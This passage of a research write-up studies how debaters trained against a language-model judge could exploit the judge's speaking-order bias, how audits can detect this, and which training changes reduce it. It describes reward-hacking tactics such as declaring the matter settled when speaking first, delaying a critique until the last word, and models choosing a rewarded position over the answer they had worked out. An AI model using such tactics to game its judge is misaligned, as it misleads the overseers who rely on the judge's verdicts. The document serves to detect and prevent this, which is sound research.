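The judge saw the two debaters in random order, which may help explain why no effect of position appeared. Random order gives each debater both slots about equally often, so an overall win rate hides any difference between the slots. The tournament that measured the debaters' skill similarly balanced sides by having each pair of models debate each question twice, exchanging answers. The model with the higher average confidence won. A debater that used one tactic when shown first and another when shown second would just look like a better debater.

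The debaters probably had little last-word advantage to exploit. The rounds were simultaneous, and the judge was about as accurate after one round as after two. Arnesen and colleagues conclude that rebuttals had little influence on the judge's decisions.

### Learning from position outside debate

Models can learn to use position when doing so is rewarded. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, trained language models on multiple-choice mathematics questions whose correct answer was always option A, then tested them on questions with shuffled answers. Llama 3.1 8B chose A 94% of the time and had an accuracy of 31%, compared with 26% and 82% for a copy trained on shuffled answers. Some models worked out the correct number and then chose A anyway, but the larger Qwen 2.5 models mostly did not adopt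 the shortcut.

The copy trained on shuffled answers makes this result convincing, and the debate experiments have no equivalent. But the multiple-choice task is also much easier to exploit than debate. A model can pick option A directly, whereas a debater can't pick its slot and would have to discover a way of writing that works better in the slot it is given.

That discovery depends on the debater as well as the judge. In experiments without debate, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (*Which Loopholes Get Found?*, 2026) predicted which flaw a model would exploit first by multiplying how often the judge accepted a bad response by how often the model already produced it. This method was right in all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, while the judge's acceptance rate alone was right in only 6. Applied to debate, this means that a debater will learn to exploit even a strongly biased judge only if it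 happens to use a tactic that depends on its speaking slot often enough for training to reinforce it. Nobody has measured how often untrained debaters use such tactics.

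## How can exploitation of position be detected?

To detect exploitation, researchers need results for each speaking position at several stages of training, because overall judge accuracy and overall win rate can both stay the same while position comes to decide many more debates.

### An average that hides the change

Suppose one debater argues for the true answer and the other for a false one, and the true side speaks first in half of the debates. These figures are invented:

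| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy, true side first | 66% | 50% |
| Judge's accuracy, true side second | 64% | 80% |
| Judge's accuracy overall | 65% | 65% |
| First slot's win rate | 51% | 35% |
| Second slot's win rate | 49% | 65% |

The first speaker wins when it argues the true side and the judge is right, or when it argues the false side and the judge is wrong. After training, it wins 50% of debates when arguing the true side and 20% when arguing the false side. Each case makes up half the debates, so it wins 35% overall. The gap in win rate has grown from 2 points in favour of the first speaker to 30 points in favour of the second, but the judge's overall accuracy does not show this change.

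The true side's advantage, apart from its speaking position, rose from 0.62 to 0.69 in log-odds. The average also does not show this improvement, because the larger order effect cancelled the benefit.

*OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for correcting rankings made by language-model judges, analyses this side effect of averaging. Let D be the difference between the two slots' win rates when the arguments are equally good. For nearly equal arguments, averaging over both orders multiplies the judge's apparent sensitivity to quality by about 1 − D². A judge that picks the first of two equally good arguments 90% of the time has a D of 0.8, so it appears only 36% as sensitive as it is. In the example above, D is 1/3 after training, so the factor is 0.89. This brings the advantage of 0.69 back to 0.62, which corresponds to 65% accuracy.

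An audit for exploitation therefore has to keep the slots apart. No published training experiment has carried out all five of the following steps.

### Step 1: Measure the slot gap at each checkpoint

The researcher saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, at several points in training. Each checkpoint debates a copy of itself on the same set of questions, none of them used in training, and the researcher records which slot wins. The judge, prompt and labels should be the same as in training.

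Each question needs two debates, with the assigned answers swapped between the slots. Otherwise, the easier answers might fall in one slot more often, as may have happened in the detective-story study by Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues. Swapping the answers doesn't require knowing which is true.

Small gaps take many debates to measure. When the two slots have nearly equal win rates, the standard error of the slot gap is about 1/√n for n independent debates. With 400 debates, the 95% confidence interval extends about 10 points either way. Narrowing it to 5 points either way takes about 1,500 debates, and measuring a change between two checkpoints with the same precision takes about 3,000 debates at each.

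Debates on the same question are not independent, so confidence intervals should be calculated by resampling whole questions instead of single verdicts. Arcadia Alignment did this in its selection experiment, resampling questions, then solutions, then critiques. The resulting intervals were too wide to show whether selecting stronger critiques had a small effect.

### Step 2: Play against a frozen early version

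In self-play, both debaters change at once, and their combined win rate is always 50%. A frozen early version gives the researcher a fixed opponent. Kenton and colleagues compared checkpoints in this way, but in their format each role had a fixed slot. To study position, the trained debater has to face the early version in both slots. The results might look like this:

| Debater in first slot | Debater in second slot | Second slot's win rate |
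|---|---|---|
| Early | Early | 50% |
| Trained | Early | 40% |
| Early | Trained | 73% |
| Trained | Trained | 65% |

The trained debater beats the early one 60% of the time when it speaks first and 73% when it speaks second. Training has raised its log-odds of winning by 0.4 in the first position and 1.0 in the second. A general improvement in argument would raise them by the same amount in both.

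Win percentages can mislead here if the judge is biased. In the earlier model with a bias of 1.5, the same improvement in an argument raised the win rate by 10 percentage points in the favoured slot and 20 in the other.

This step shows in which speaking position the debater has improved, but doesn't establish that it is exploiting the judge's bias. In a sequential debate, it may have become better at answering its opponent when it speaks second.

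### Step 3: Run the swap test on the same transcripts

Next, the judge rereads the Step 1 transcripts with the display order reversed and the labels unchanged, which isolates its response to order. Counting how many verdicts flip in each direction, for transcripts from both early and late checkpoints, shows whether training has made the speeches' success depend more on order.

The test works best on simultaneous debates. If a debate has several rounds, the researcher can swap the two speeches within each round but keep the rounds in order, so that a second-round reply still follows the speech it answers. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used this method and avoided sequential debates because of earlier evidence that they can favour the second speaker.

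Reversing the order of speeches in a sequential debate makes it incoherent. In the mill debate, the judge would read that the carts used a ford before anyone had mentioned carts, so the reply would seem pointless. The bridge debater would then seem to ignore an objection the judge had already read. If the verdict changed, the cause might be confusion, order bias or both.

Reversing the early model's transcripts as well gives a rough control for the confusion that reversal causes. The control is rough because trained debaters may answer each other more directly, in which case reversing their debates would cause more confusion.

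### Step 4: Move one speech to the other slot

The swap test moves both speeches at once. A researcher can test whether a speech suits a particular slot by moving it while keeping the opponent's text the same.

Take the earlier example in which the mill debater declares the matter settled. The declaration adds 0.8 to its log-odds in the first slot only and costs 0.5 in either. The judge also favours any first speech by 0.4. The researcher takes one speech that the debater wrote for each slot and tests both in both slots, against an opposing speech as strong as the one without the declaration:

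| Mill speech | Win rate when shown first | Win rate when shown second | Gain from being first (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written for the first slot, with the declaration | 67% | 29% | 1.6 |
| Written for the second slot, without it | 60% | 40% | 0.8 |

Both speeches do better when shown first because of the judge's constant bias, but the speech with the declaration gains 0.8 more than the other. Subtracting one row from the other removes the constant bias, so this 0.8 is how much the tactic's value depends on the slot.

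A debater that can't tell which slot it has might use the same tactic in both. Moving either speech to the other slot would then have the same effect, so the researcher should also test speeches from the early model on the same questions.

In a sequential debate, researchers can test for exploitation of position by keeping the earlier speeches fixed and changing what the prompt tells the debater. For example, they could tell some final speakers that the opponent will reply, even though it won't. If those speeches are more careful and win less often than the other final speeches, the debater has learned to take advantage of the last word. This method is better than reordering the speeches, because an opening speech moved to the end would leave the opponent's points unanswered.

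The same method could test the Qwen critic that agreed with a solution at first and attacked it in its final speech. If the critic attacked immediately when told it had only one speech, its initial agreement must have depended on expecting another. That wouldn't show whether the late attack works because of order bias or because the proposer can't answer it. Experimenters could help to separate the two by letting the proposer reply and showing the judge that reply before the attack in some readings and after it in others. The readings that put the reply first would have the incoherence described above.

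### Step 5: Repeat with another judge

Judging the same transcripts with a second judge shows whether the debater's advantage depends on the judge used in training. This requires no new debates.

The second judge should have a different order bias from the first. Otherwise both may reward the same tactic, as the two judges used by Arnesen and colleagues might have done.

Judges with very different biases are easy to find. *BayesJudge* (2026) used swapped pairs to estimate the order bias of three models that compared summaries. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost none, GPT-4o-mini moderately favoured the second summary, and Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured it. Claude Haiku 4.5 clearly chose by position in 795 cases, and it picked the second summary in 794 of them. These biases could differ in debates, so the researcher would need to measure them again with the swap test.

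If the advantage of speaking last disappears with a judge that has no order bias, it probably depended on the original judge's bias. If it remains, it may come from the opponent having no chance to reply, or from another weakness that both judges share, such as trusting emphatic language.

### A gap that grows without any new tactic

The slot gap can also grow just because the arguments become closer in strength, as the earlier model showed. An audit has to separate this effect from slot-specific learning.

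In the next example, the judge favours the first slot by 1 throughout training, but the stronger side's advantage falls from 3 to 0.5:

| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger side's win rate when first | 98% | 82% |
| Stronger side's win rate when second | 88% | 38% |
| Slot gap | 10 points | 44 points |

The gap between the stronger side's win rates when it speaks first and second has more than quadrupled, although the judge's bias hasn't changed. Early in training, the stronger side's log-odds of winning are 4 when it speaks first and 2 when it speaks second. Late in training, they are 1.5 and −0.5. The bias is half the difference between the two log-odds, which is 1 in both cases.

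This calculation works only if the researcher compares the two orders for each question. If the researcher pools all the debates instead, the first speaker wins 55% of them early in training and 72% late in training. In log-odds, these rates are 0.2 and 0.9, so the bias would seem to have grown.

With many questions, researchers can fit a statistical model that estimates the strength of the arguments and the order bias together. *DIAL* (2026) describes models of this kind, which extend the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for turning pairwise results into scores. In the version used in *OSCAR*, the main terms are:

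log-odds that the first text wins = γ(s₁ − s₂) + β

Here, s₁ and s₂ are the scores of the two texts, γ is the judge's sensitivity to the difference between them, and β is its order bias. *OSCAR* can also include a term for length, which is useful if debaters write more in one slot.

In an audit, the researcher would estimate β separately for each checkpoint. If the slot gap grows but β doesn't, the arguments have probably become more evenly matched. If β grows even though the judge is frozen, the speeches have changed how much order matters. Step 4 can then show which speeches are responsible.

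### A gap that stays level despite new tactics

A constant slot gap doesn't rule out exploitation either. In self-play, both copies learn the same tactics, and the effects can cancel.

Suppose the debater learns to declare the matter settled when it speaks first and to accuse its opponent of evading the question when it speaks last. Each tactic adds 0.8 to its log-odds of winning in that position and would add nothing in the other. When two copies debate each other, the two gains cancel, so the win rate for each position stays the same.

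Playing the trained debater against its early version (Step 2) can show that the debater has changed. If the early debaters were evenly matched in both slots, the trained one now wins 69% of the time from either. But a general improvement in argument could produce the same result, so Step 2 isn't enough to detect tactics that exploit position.

Swapping the order of the speeches distinguishes exploitation of position from better evidence. A speech written for one slot loses its advantage in the other, whereas better evidence would usually help in both.

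### Choosing a metric when roles are fixed

When experimenters assign each debater an answer and put the correct answer in each speaking slot equally often, a judge that always picks the same slot is right 50% of the time. Accuracy averaged over both orders then fairly measures how well the judge finds the truth, but it doesn't show how much the judge favors one slot.

In proposer–critic debates, plain accuracy can reward a judge that always gives the same verdict, so Elasky and colleagues used macro-F1. The F1 score for correct solutions combines two rates: the share of accepted solutions that are correct, and the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts. Macro-F1 averages this with the equivalent score for wrong solutions. With the numbers from the earlier MCC formula, it is:

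macro-F1 = ½ × [2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) + 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN)]

A judge that accepted everything when 70 of 100 solutions were correct would get only 0.41.

Macro-F1 favours judges whose verdicts are more evenly divided, even if they are guessing. Suppose half of the solutions are correct. A judge that accepts half of them at random scores 0.50, while one that accepts 90% at random scores 0.40, although both are right half the time. Judges tend to accept more solutions when no critic is present, so macro-F1 could exaggerate the benefit of adding a critic.

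For the stronger of two pairings of Qwen models, which debated programming problems, the judge's acceptance rates explain little of the critic's benefit. Random verdicts with the same acceptance rates would score 0.498 with a critic and 0.487 without one, a difference of 0.011, whereas the measured difference was 0.14. The choice of metric still affects how large the benefit seems. In the same debates, the critic raised plain accuracy by 7.6 percentage points and balanced accuracy by 14.3.

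Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct solutions the judge accepts and the share of wrong ones it rejects. A judge that guesses has a balanced accuracy of 50%, however often it accepts, and a Youden's J (twice the balanced accuracy minus one) of zero.

Even these measures can miss a shift towards the last speaker. Here is an invented case in which 70 of 100 solutions are correct and the critic always speaks last and argues for rejection:

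| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 80% | 60% |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 40% | 20% |
| Balanced accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Critic's win rate | 32% | 52% |

The judge now sides with the critic much more often, whether or not the critic is right, but balanced accuracy hasn't changed. Researchers should therefore report acceptance rates for correct and wrong solutions separately.

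In the three pairings where debate helped, Elasky and colleagues found that the judge's acceptance rate for wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while its rejection rate for correct ones stayed about the same. A simple preference for the critic's slot would usually have made the judge reject more of both. However, the critic was free to agree with the proposer and had not been trained against the judge.

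### What can be tracked without correct answers

All five steps need only the verdicts, the speaking slots and the debate texts, so researchers can do them without knowing which answers are correct. Researchers can also count how often debaters in each slot concede, repeat themselves or use emphatic language, and check whether these habits diverge between slots during training.

The swap test also gives a minimum for the judge's error rate. If exactly one of the two answers is right and the judge reverses its verdict when the order changes, one of its two verdicts must be wrong. A judge that reverses on 30% of debates is therefore wrong in at least 15% of its verdicts. Its error rate could be much higher, because it can also give the same wrong verdict in both orders.

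Without correct answers, researchers can't tell whether a tactic that works equally well in both slots reflects better arguments or deception. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, proved a version of this limit for judges that compare fixed texts. If elaborate answers win more often, they might be better, or the judge might just favor elaboration. Raising the assumed quality of every elaborate answer by one unit and lowering the judge's assumed bonus for elaboration by one unit leaves the predicted verdicts unchanged. In tests on 48 sets of answers and verdicts, even 26 times as many comparisons gave no information about which explanation was right.

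Researchers can separate order bias from argument quality by putting the same text in both positions, because its quality stays the same. In the same way, they can measure how much more a tactic helps in one position than in the other. But they can't separate quality from the part of the tactic's effect that is the same in both positions.

Xu and colleagues suggest two ways around the limit. One is to present the same content in two styles, so that only the style can explain a difference in the verdicts. In their tests, GPT-4o-mini chose the elaborate version every time when the content was equally good. In a debate, a researcher could rewrite a harsh critique in neutral language without changing its claims. This would measure the effect of the harshness, but not whether the claims are true.

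The other method is to check the judge's decisions on a small set of cases with trusted answers. This would show whether the judge's accuracy is falling during training and which speaking position gains from its errors. But the trusted cases have to resemble the training questions, and they may be hard to obtain for the tasks that debate is meant to supervise.

Asking people to spot manipulation is unlikely to replace these tests. After judging the detective-story debates, participants in the study by Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues reported biased debating in 55% of the debates that contained a persuasive device and in 49% of those that didn't. They identified both the type of device and the side that used it in only 11% of cases. The participants were ordinary readers who saw one debate each, so an auditor comparing many speeches from the same model would probably do better.

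## Which changes to training prevent it, and at what cost?

No known change prevents every form of exploitation. Judging each debate in both display orders cancels a constant order bias, but tactics that work better in one slot are still partly rewarded, and the method doesn't suit sequential debates. Other changes hide from debaters which slot they are in, change who gets the last word, or make the judge less biased. Of the changes below, only word limits and a closing rebuttal have been tested by training debaters with and without them, and neither comparison isolated order bias.

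### Averaging over both display orders

Khan and colleagues had their language-model judge read every debate twice, with the answers, labels and speeches swapped in the second reading. Averaging the two results cancels both a preference for the first speech and a preference for the letter "A", so the experimenter doesn't need to know which the judge has.

How well this works as a training reward depends on what the experimenter averages. In the earlier model, a debater whose argument is stronger by d wins with log-odds d + b in the favoured slot and d − b in the other. The average log-odds are:

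½ × [(d + b) + (d − b)] = d

A constant bias of any size cancels exactly, leaving the reward that an unbiased judge would give. Probabilities don't behave as well:

average probability = ½ × [σ(d + b) + σ(d − b)]

With b = 1.5, this gives:

| Argument compared with the opponent's | Unbiased judge | Average over both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker by 1 | 27% | 35% |
| Equally strong | 50% | 50% |
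| Stronger by 1 | 73% | 65% |

With averaging over both speaking slots, equally strong debaters each win half the time, but a better argument still raises the reward less than it would under an unbiased judge. For evenly matched debaters, the learning signal is 0.15 in either slot, so the average is also 0.15, compared with 0.25 under an unbiased judge.

It does solve two other problems described earlier. The favoured debater no longer has a reason to play safe while its opponent gambles, because the safe argument and the bold claim each win 50% of the time when averaged over both orders. And if the model imitates winning speeches, the training data no longer includes more weak speeches from one slot than from the other.

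The remaining loss of signal depends on the judge. *BayesJudge* estimated position effects of 0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and 2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5. If these figures are log-odds, as is usual for such models, averaging probabilities would leave learning signals of about 0.25, 0.23 and 0.08, respectively. With a judge as biased as Claude Haiku 4.5, replacing it would help more than averaging.

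Averaging log-odds avoids the loss but needs a judge that reports probabilities. A share of eight votes can't be used instead, because a unanimous vote has infinite log-odds. Averaging log-odds also works poorly with overconfident judges, because the more extreme of two contradictory verdicts decides the reward. Suppose a judge gives the mill debater a 98% chance in one order and a 0.1% chance in the other. The average probability is 49%, close to a tie, but the average log-odds are −1.5, which corresponds to 18%. This could happen often with a judge like GPT-4-Turbo, which sometimes reversed its verdict while remaining almost certain.

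If the judge gives only a verdict and reverses it when the speaking order changes, each debater gets half a point. This is fairer than giving the whole point to the debater in the favoured slot, but every speech in that comparison then earns the same score, so the debaters learn nothing from it. At the reversal rate that *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* measured for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, about a quarter of comparisons would give no training signal.

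### Tactics that survive averaging

Suppose a way of arguing adds 1 to a debater's log-odds when the judge reads its speech last, and nothing when the judge reads it first. Over both orders, the tactic earns:

½ × (1 + 0) = 0.5

The debater therefore still has a reason to learn it. Averaging halves the incentive but doesn't remove it.

Whether the tactic is worth using depends on how much it reduces the debater's reward in either slot, for example by taking space from evidence. If the tactic adds g in one slot and subtracts c in both, a debater that knows it has the right slot gains g − c. When the reward is averaged over both slots, it gains g/2 − c. Declaring the matter settled added 0.8 when speaking first and subtracted 0.5 in both slots, so its average effect is −0.1 and training would discourage it. A tactic with the same gain and a loss of 0.2 would still add 0.2 on average.

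If a tactic survives averaging, the debater would use it in every speech, because each speech now occupies both slots and tailoring it to one gains nothing. A comparison of speeches written for different slots would then find no difference. Only a comparison with an early version of the debater could reveal that its speeches had changed.

### The cost of a second reading

Judging each debate in both orders requires no new speeches, but it doubles the number of readings if the judge would otherwise read each debate once. If the judge already votes several times, the votes can be split between the two orders with no extra readings. Kenton and colleagues collected eight votes on each debate, and a similar system for simultaneous debates could take four in each order. When the arguments are equally strong, votes vary by chance equally in both orders, so splitting them adds no noise.

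Balancing the order exactly may not be necessary either. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), which studies position bias in judges that score with a rubric, reports that random order often works as well as exact balancing for the same number of model calls.

Balancing speaking order takes more work in sequential debates than in simultaneous ones, because it requires generating a second debate, with the other model opening, as well as judging it. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran both formats with four models on 145 subjective questions, most of them moral dilemmas. For each question, they judged 12 simultaneous debates in both orders, which gave 24 verdicts. They judged the 12 sequential debates only once each, because swapping the speeches would have made them incoherent, and alternated which model opened instead. Even this is impossible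 in a proposer–critic format, because the critic can't write before it has a solution to criticise.

### Randomising the slots

Assigning speaking slots at random stops any answer or side from always getting the favoured slot. If the judge reads the case for "yes" first in half of the debates, debaters no longer gain an order advantage by choosing "yes". Randomising takes almost no extra work, but the order bias still adds noise to the rewards.

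A debater can still exploit its speaking slot if random assignment is the only change to training. In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) propose that a model will learn to ignore a misleading cue only if the cue doesn't predict its reward. They added claims such as "90% of people choose X" to multiple-choice questions and made the claims right half the time, so the model gained nothing by following them.

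In that experiment the reward depended on the correct answer, whereas in debate it depends on the biased judge. Randomly assigned speaking slots don't predict which answer is correct, but they still predict which debater will win and which tactics will work. A debater that knows its slot can therefore get the full benefit of a tactic that works better in that slot.

A simple improvement for simultaneous debates is to choose the display order at random after both debaters have written. A tactic worth 1 in last place and 0 in first is then worth 0.5 on average, the same as when the judge reads both orders, but each reward is noisier. As with the paired speeches described earlier, all versions of one speech should be shown in the same order.

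Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters with a random display order, but no experiment has compared this with training on a fixed order. Outside debate, *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) randomised the order of two responses when collecting rewards for training. It also reports that its own judge was stable when the order changed, while one competing judge's score on an instruction-following test shifted by 46.2 points. These figures describe the judges, so they don't show whether random order changed what the trained model learned.

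### Hiding the slot from the debater

Khan and colleagues showed each debater a transcript with its own arguments first, whatever the order in the judge's version. They also gave both debaters the same instructions, apart from the answer each had to defend, and they recommend identical prompts for reinforcement learning too. The main purpose was to allow clean swaps, but the arrangement also keeps debaters from choosing tactics to suit their speaking position.

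Speaking-order bias can also return when a model selects among candidate speeches. To find persuasive speeches, Khan and colleagues generated up to 32 candidates and had a model rate each one opposite a stock reply, "My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong." They don't describe swapping the speaking order at this step. If all of a debater's candidates appeared in the same slot, a bias that shifted every rating equally couldn't change their ranking, but the selection could still favour speeches that suited that slot. Rating every candidate in both orders would reduce this effect.

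In a sequential debate, the opponent's speech gives the slot away. The system can still hide when the debate will end. Consider the critic in the Qwen experiment, which agreed with a solution at first and attacked it in its final speech. Suppose that a critic attacking from the start wins 60% of the time, however long the debate lasts. A critic that delays its attack wins 70% of the time if it gets a second speech, but only 10% if the debate ends after its first. If the debate ends there with probability q, delaying wins:

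0.7 × (1 − q) + 0.1 × q = 0.7 − 0.6q

With these invented figures, delaying is no longer worthwhile once q exceeds one in six. The drawback of a random ending is that some debates end before the proposer has answered the critique. It also wouldn't stop the critic from attacking every solution, and nobody seems to have tried it in debate training.

### Writing at the same time

In simultaneous rounds, neither debater gains an advantage by reading the other's current speech first. Carro and colleagues found that the sequential format significantly favoured the second debater, who has read that speech and so has one more opportunity to attack. They did not train their debaters against the judge, and doing so might increase this advantage.

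Having debaters speak simultaneously delays their replies to each other and prevents them from replying to arguments made in the final round. Khan and colleagues examined the simultaneous debates that human judges had got wrong and found that in 26% of them, the debater arguing for the correct answer hadn't responded adequately to its opponent. More rounds give debaters more opportunities to respond but can overwhelm a weak judge. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy as a judge fell significantly after two rounds, while GPT-4-Turbo's stayed high.

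The researchers who ran the Qwen experiment suggest a narrower change: having the proposer and critic write their final statements simultaneously. This would stop the critic from tailoring its last speech to the proposer's, but a delayed attack would still go unanswered, because the proposer would write its final statement after reading the critic's agreement and before seeing the attack. A rule against new objections in the final statement would address the delayed attack more directly, if the judge could enforce it.

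They also suggest penalizing the critic heavily if the proposer can show that a critique is spurious, which would give the critic a reason to be accurate. But the proposer would gain by calling every critique spurious, so someone would have to decide which accusations were justified. If the same weak judge decided, the debaters could manipulate that decision too.

### Giving the proposer a closing rebuttal

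A closing rebuttal lets the proposer correct false claims, but it also lets the proposer benefit from any bias towards the last speaker. In the training experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the rebuttal helped only when the researchers had weakened the judge. With the rebuttal, the weakened judge's reliability started lower than the normal judge's did with only a critique, but declined about as fast. The researchers suggest that the rate of decline may affect the proposer's accuracy more than the starting level does.

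Adding a rebuttal after the critique also leaves less training for the solutions. If the system picks all turns equally often, the share of each batch that trains the solution would fall from about half to a third. Debate was already slower than training the proposer alone, partly because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter of its value to keep the two roles stable.

### Limiting the length of speeches

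A word limit doesn't change which speaking slot the judge prefers, but it restricts what a debater can do with its slot. A critic who speaks last can't overwhelm the judge with a long list of unanswered objections.

Khan and colleagues asked debaters for 100 words and rejected speeches outside a range of 70 to 150, so they had to generate three candidates for every speech they needed. Kenton and colleagues instead subtracted a penalty that grew with the number of words above the limit. They tested limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, and all three stopped the critic from taking over.

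They regard the loss of nuance under a tight word limit as a serious drawback. A critic limited to 100 words may be unable to explain a subtle error, even when a longer explanation would help the judge. These are the errors a weak judge is least likely to find alone, so the limit works against one purpose of debate.

Choosing the limit is also harder outside mathematics. Kenton and colleagues knew the correct answers, so they could see that the judge stayed reliable. Without known answers, an experimenter could see that the critic was winning nearly every debate, but couldn't tell whether a more moderate win rate came from good critiques.

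### Training the judge to be consistent

The changes described so far work around the judge's order bias. Training the judge can reduce the bias itself, which also restores some of the learning signal. If training halved the bias b from 1.5 to 0.75, the signal between evenly matched debaters would rise from 0.15 to 0.22.

Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, trained judges with reinforcement learning on 22,000 pairs of answers. They built the pairs so that they knew which answer was better, for instance by having a model answer a distorted version of a user's request. The judge saw each pair in both orders. In one version, it earned a reward only if it chose the better answer both times. They tested the judges on PPE Correctness, a set of answer pairs from tasks with checkable answers, and on JudgeBench. These are the results for the 8B models:

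| Judge | Verdicts reversed, PPE | Right in both orders, PPE | Verdicts reversed, JudgeBench | Right in both orders, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before training | 44.1% | 30.2% | 37.4% | 32.3% |
| Trained on one random order per pair | 36.7% | 38.3% | 32.9% | 36.6% |
| Trained on both orders | 36.8% | 39.1% | 27.7% | 42.0% |
| Rewarded only if right in both orders | 28.7% | 43.9% | 26.0% | 45.4% |

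On PPE, training on both orders did not reduce reversals compared with training on one random order, so the improvement came from the stricter reward. More than a quarter of verdicts still depended on order. A 70B judge trained on both orders without the stricter reward reversed about 21% of its verdicts.

The remaining bias can also change direction. On JudgeBench, the judge trained on both orders was right 63.1% of the time in the original order and 51.4% when the answers were swapped. With the stricter reward, the figures were 52.3% and 64.6%. A judge with fewer reversals may favour a different slot, so the experimenter has to measure its bias again before training debaters against it.

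A judge can give the same verdict in both speaking orders and still be wrong. EvalPlanner, an earlier trained judge of the same size, reversed only 25.7% of its verdicts on PPE but was right in both orders on 37.3% of pairs. A judge that always chose the longer speech would be perfectly consistent, so rewarding consistency alone could strengthen another bias that debaters can exploit.

Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a judge that scores each answer separately from 0 to 10, so the order of the answers can't matter. At the 8B size, it gave tied scores on 9.4% of PPE pairs and was right on 53.8%, better than any of the judges that compared answers. A debate judge could score each side's speeches in the same way, but it would then read the claim about the millstone carts without the reply about the ford, which would remove the main benefit of debate.

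### Do debiasing gains carry over to position?

Training a model to resist one bias may not reliably reduce its bias toward the first answer. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B only on false claims of majority support. On questions from new subjects, it became much better at resisting irrelevant information, which it hadn't encountered in training. But its accuracy on those subjects fell from 47.7% to 40.9% when the correct answer came second, while staying above 90% when the correct answer came first. On new questions from the subjects used in training, accuracy with the correct answer second rose from 41.0% to 63.0%.

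When every false claim in training supported a wrong answer, the model learned to reject such claims and did worse when they supported the right one. A judge trained only on debates in which the last speaker was wrong might likewise learn to distrust the last speaker. To avoid this in proposer–critic debates, the judge would need training examples of both good and bad final critiques.

Instructing the judge to ignore irrelevant cues is cheaper. In the same study, such prompts reduced the accuracy gap between the two positions from 46 to 28 points on new subjects, but mostly by making the model less accurate when the correct answer came first. After training on written examples of resisting bias, the model used the language of independent thinking in 89% of 50 sampled responses but engaged with the subject matter in only 12%. Speaking order may therefore still influence a judge that says it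 has ignored it.

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used training data that included examples of 12 biases, including position bias. It measured the share of originally correct verdicts that became wrong when a bias acted against the correct answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average across all 12 biases fell from 26.9% to 10.8%, compared with 20.7% after the same training without the bias examples.

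The overall average is weak evidence about position bias. Position accounts for only 500 of the 4,504 test pairs, and the untrained model scored 30% on them. If that score had not changed, the overall average could still have been 10.8%, with the other biases averaging about 8.4%. The position test also always starts with the better answer first and then moves it to second place, so it detects a preference for the first position but can miss a preference for the last, which is often the bigger concern in debate.

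Training on the special examples reduced general ability somewhat. Agreement with the correct preference on JudgeBench fell from 53.4% without them to 49.7% with them, and it fell by one to three points on three other benchmarks. Adding more of them usually lowered these scores further.

None of these studies trained debaters against the improved judge. They tested it on fixed texts, whereas training a debater favors speeches that trigger whatever bias remains. A judge that reverses a quarter of its verdicts on ordinary answers might reverse far more on speeches from debaters trained to exploit its bias. Updating the judge during debate training could help, but it requires a steady supply of reliable labels. Kenton and colleagues think debate is more likely than this kind of updating to keep working as models improve, because the critic that assists the judge improves too.

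### Does each fix expose another weakness?

The researchers who ran the Qwen experiment expect many forms of debate training to fail. They are unsure whether fixing the failures one by one will produce a robust format or just reveal subtler failures.

The experiments by Kenton and colleagues give some support to this worry. When they added a critic, the proposer's impersonations were replaced by long speeches from the critic. But when they also added a word limit, the normal judge stayed reliable for much of training, so new failures don't always undo the benefit of a fix.

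Unlike the other changes, averaging the reward over both speaking orders guarantees that, for any two speeches, swapping the debaters' slots leaves the reward unchanged. Training can't change this because it follows from how the reward is calculated. But the guarantee covers only the assigned slots. A debater could still end its speech by imitating a later turn, or use a tactic that works so well in one slot that it raises its average reward.

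Word limits, rebuttals and judge training are not guaranteed to stop debaters from exploiting the judge's speaking-order bias, so an experimenter would have to test for exploitation again after each change. Proposer–critic training has to rely on these weaker measures because its speeches have a natural order that the system can't simply reverse.

| Change | What it removes | What it leaves | Cost | Tested in debate training? |
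|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-odds over both orders | All of a constant bias | Half the gain from a tactic that works in one slot | Up to twice the judging; needs reported probabilities | No |
| Average probabilities over both orders | Unequal chances between slots | Weaker learning signal; half the gain from such a tactic | Up to twice the judging | No, only in evaluation |
| Randomise the slots | Any link between slot and answer | Noise; all of the tactic's gain if the debater knows its slot | Almost none | Used, but not compared with fixed slots |
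| Hide the slot | Tailoring speeches to a slot | Tactics that pay on average | Careful prompts; impractical in sequential debates | No |
| Write simultaneously | Knowledge of the opponent's current speech | Display-order bias; unanswered final claims | Delayed or missing replies | Used, but not compared with sequential rounds |
| Closing rebuttal | The critic's last word | A last word for the proposer | An extra turn; less training on solutions | Yes; helped only a weakened judge |
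| Word limits | Domination through length | Order bias; short bluffs | Less room to explain subtle errors | Yes; stopped the critic from dominating |
| Train the judge for consistency | Some of the order bias | At least a fifth of verdicts reversed in the *J1* tests | Labelled pairs; possible loss of general ability | No, only on benchmarks |
| Score each side separately | Display-order bias | Preferences for style or length | Ties; no weighing of replies | No, only on benchmarks |
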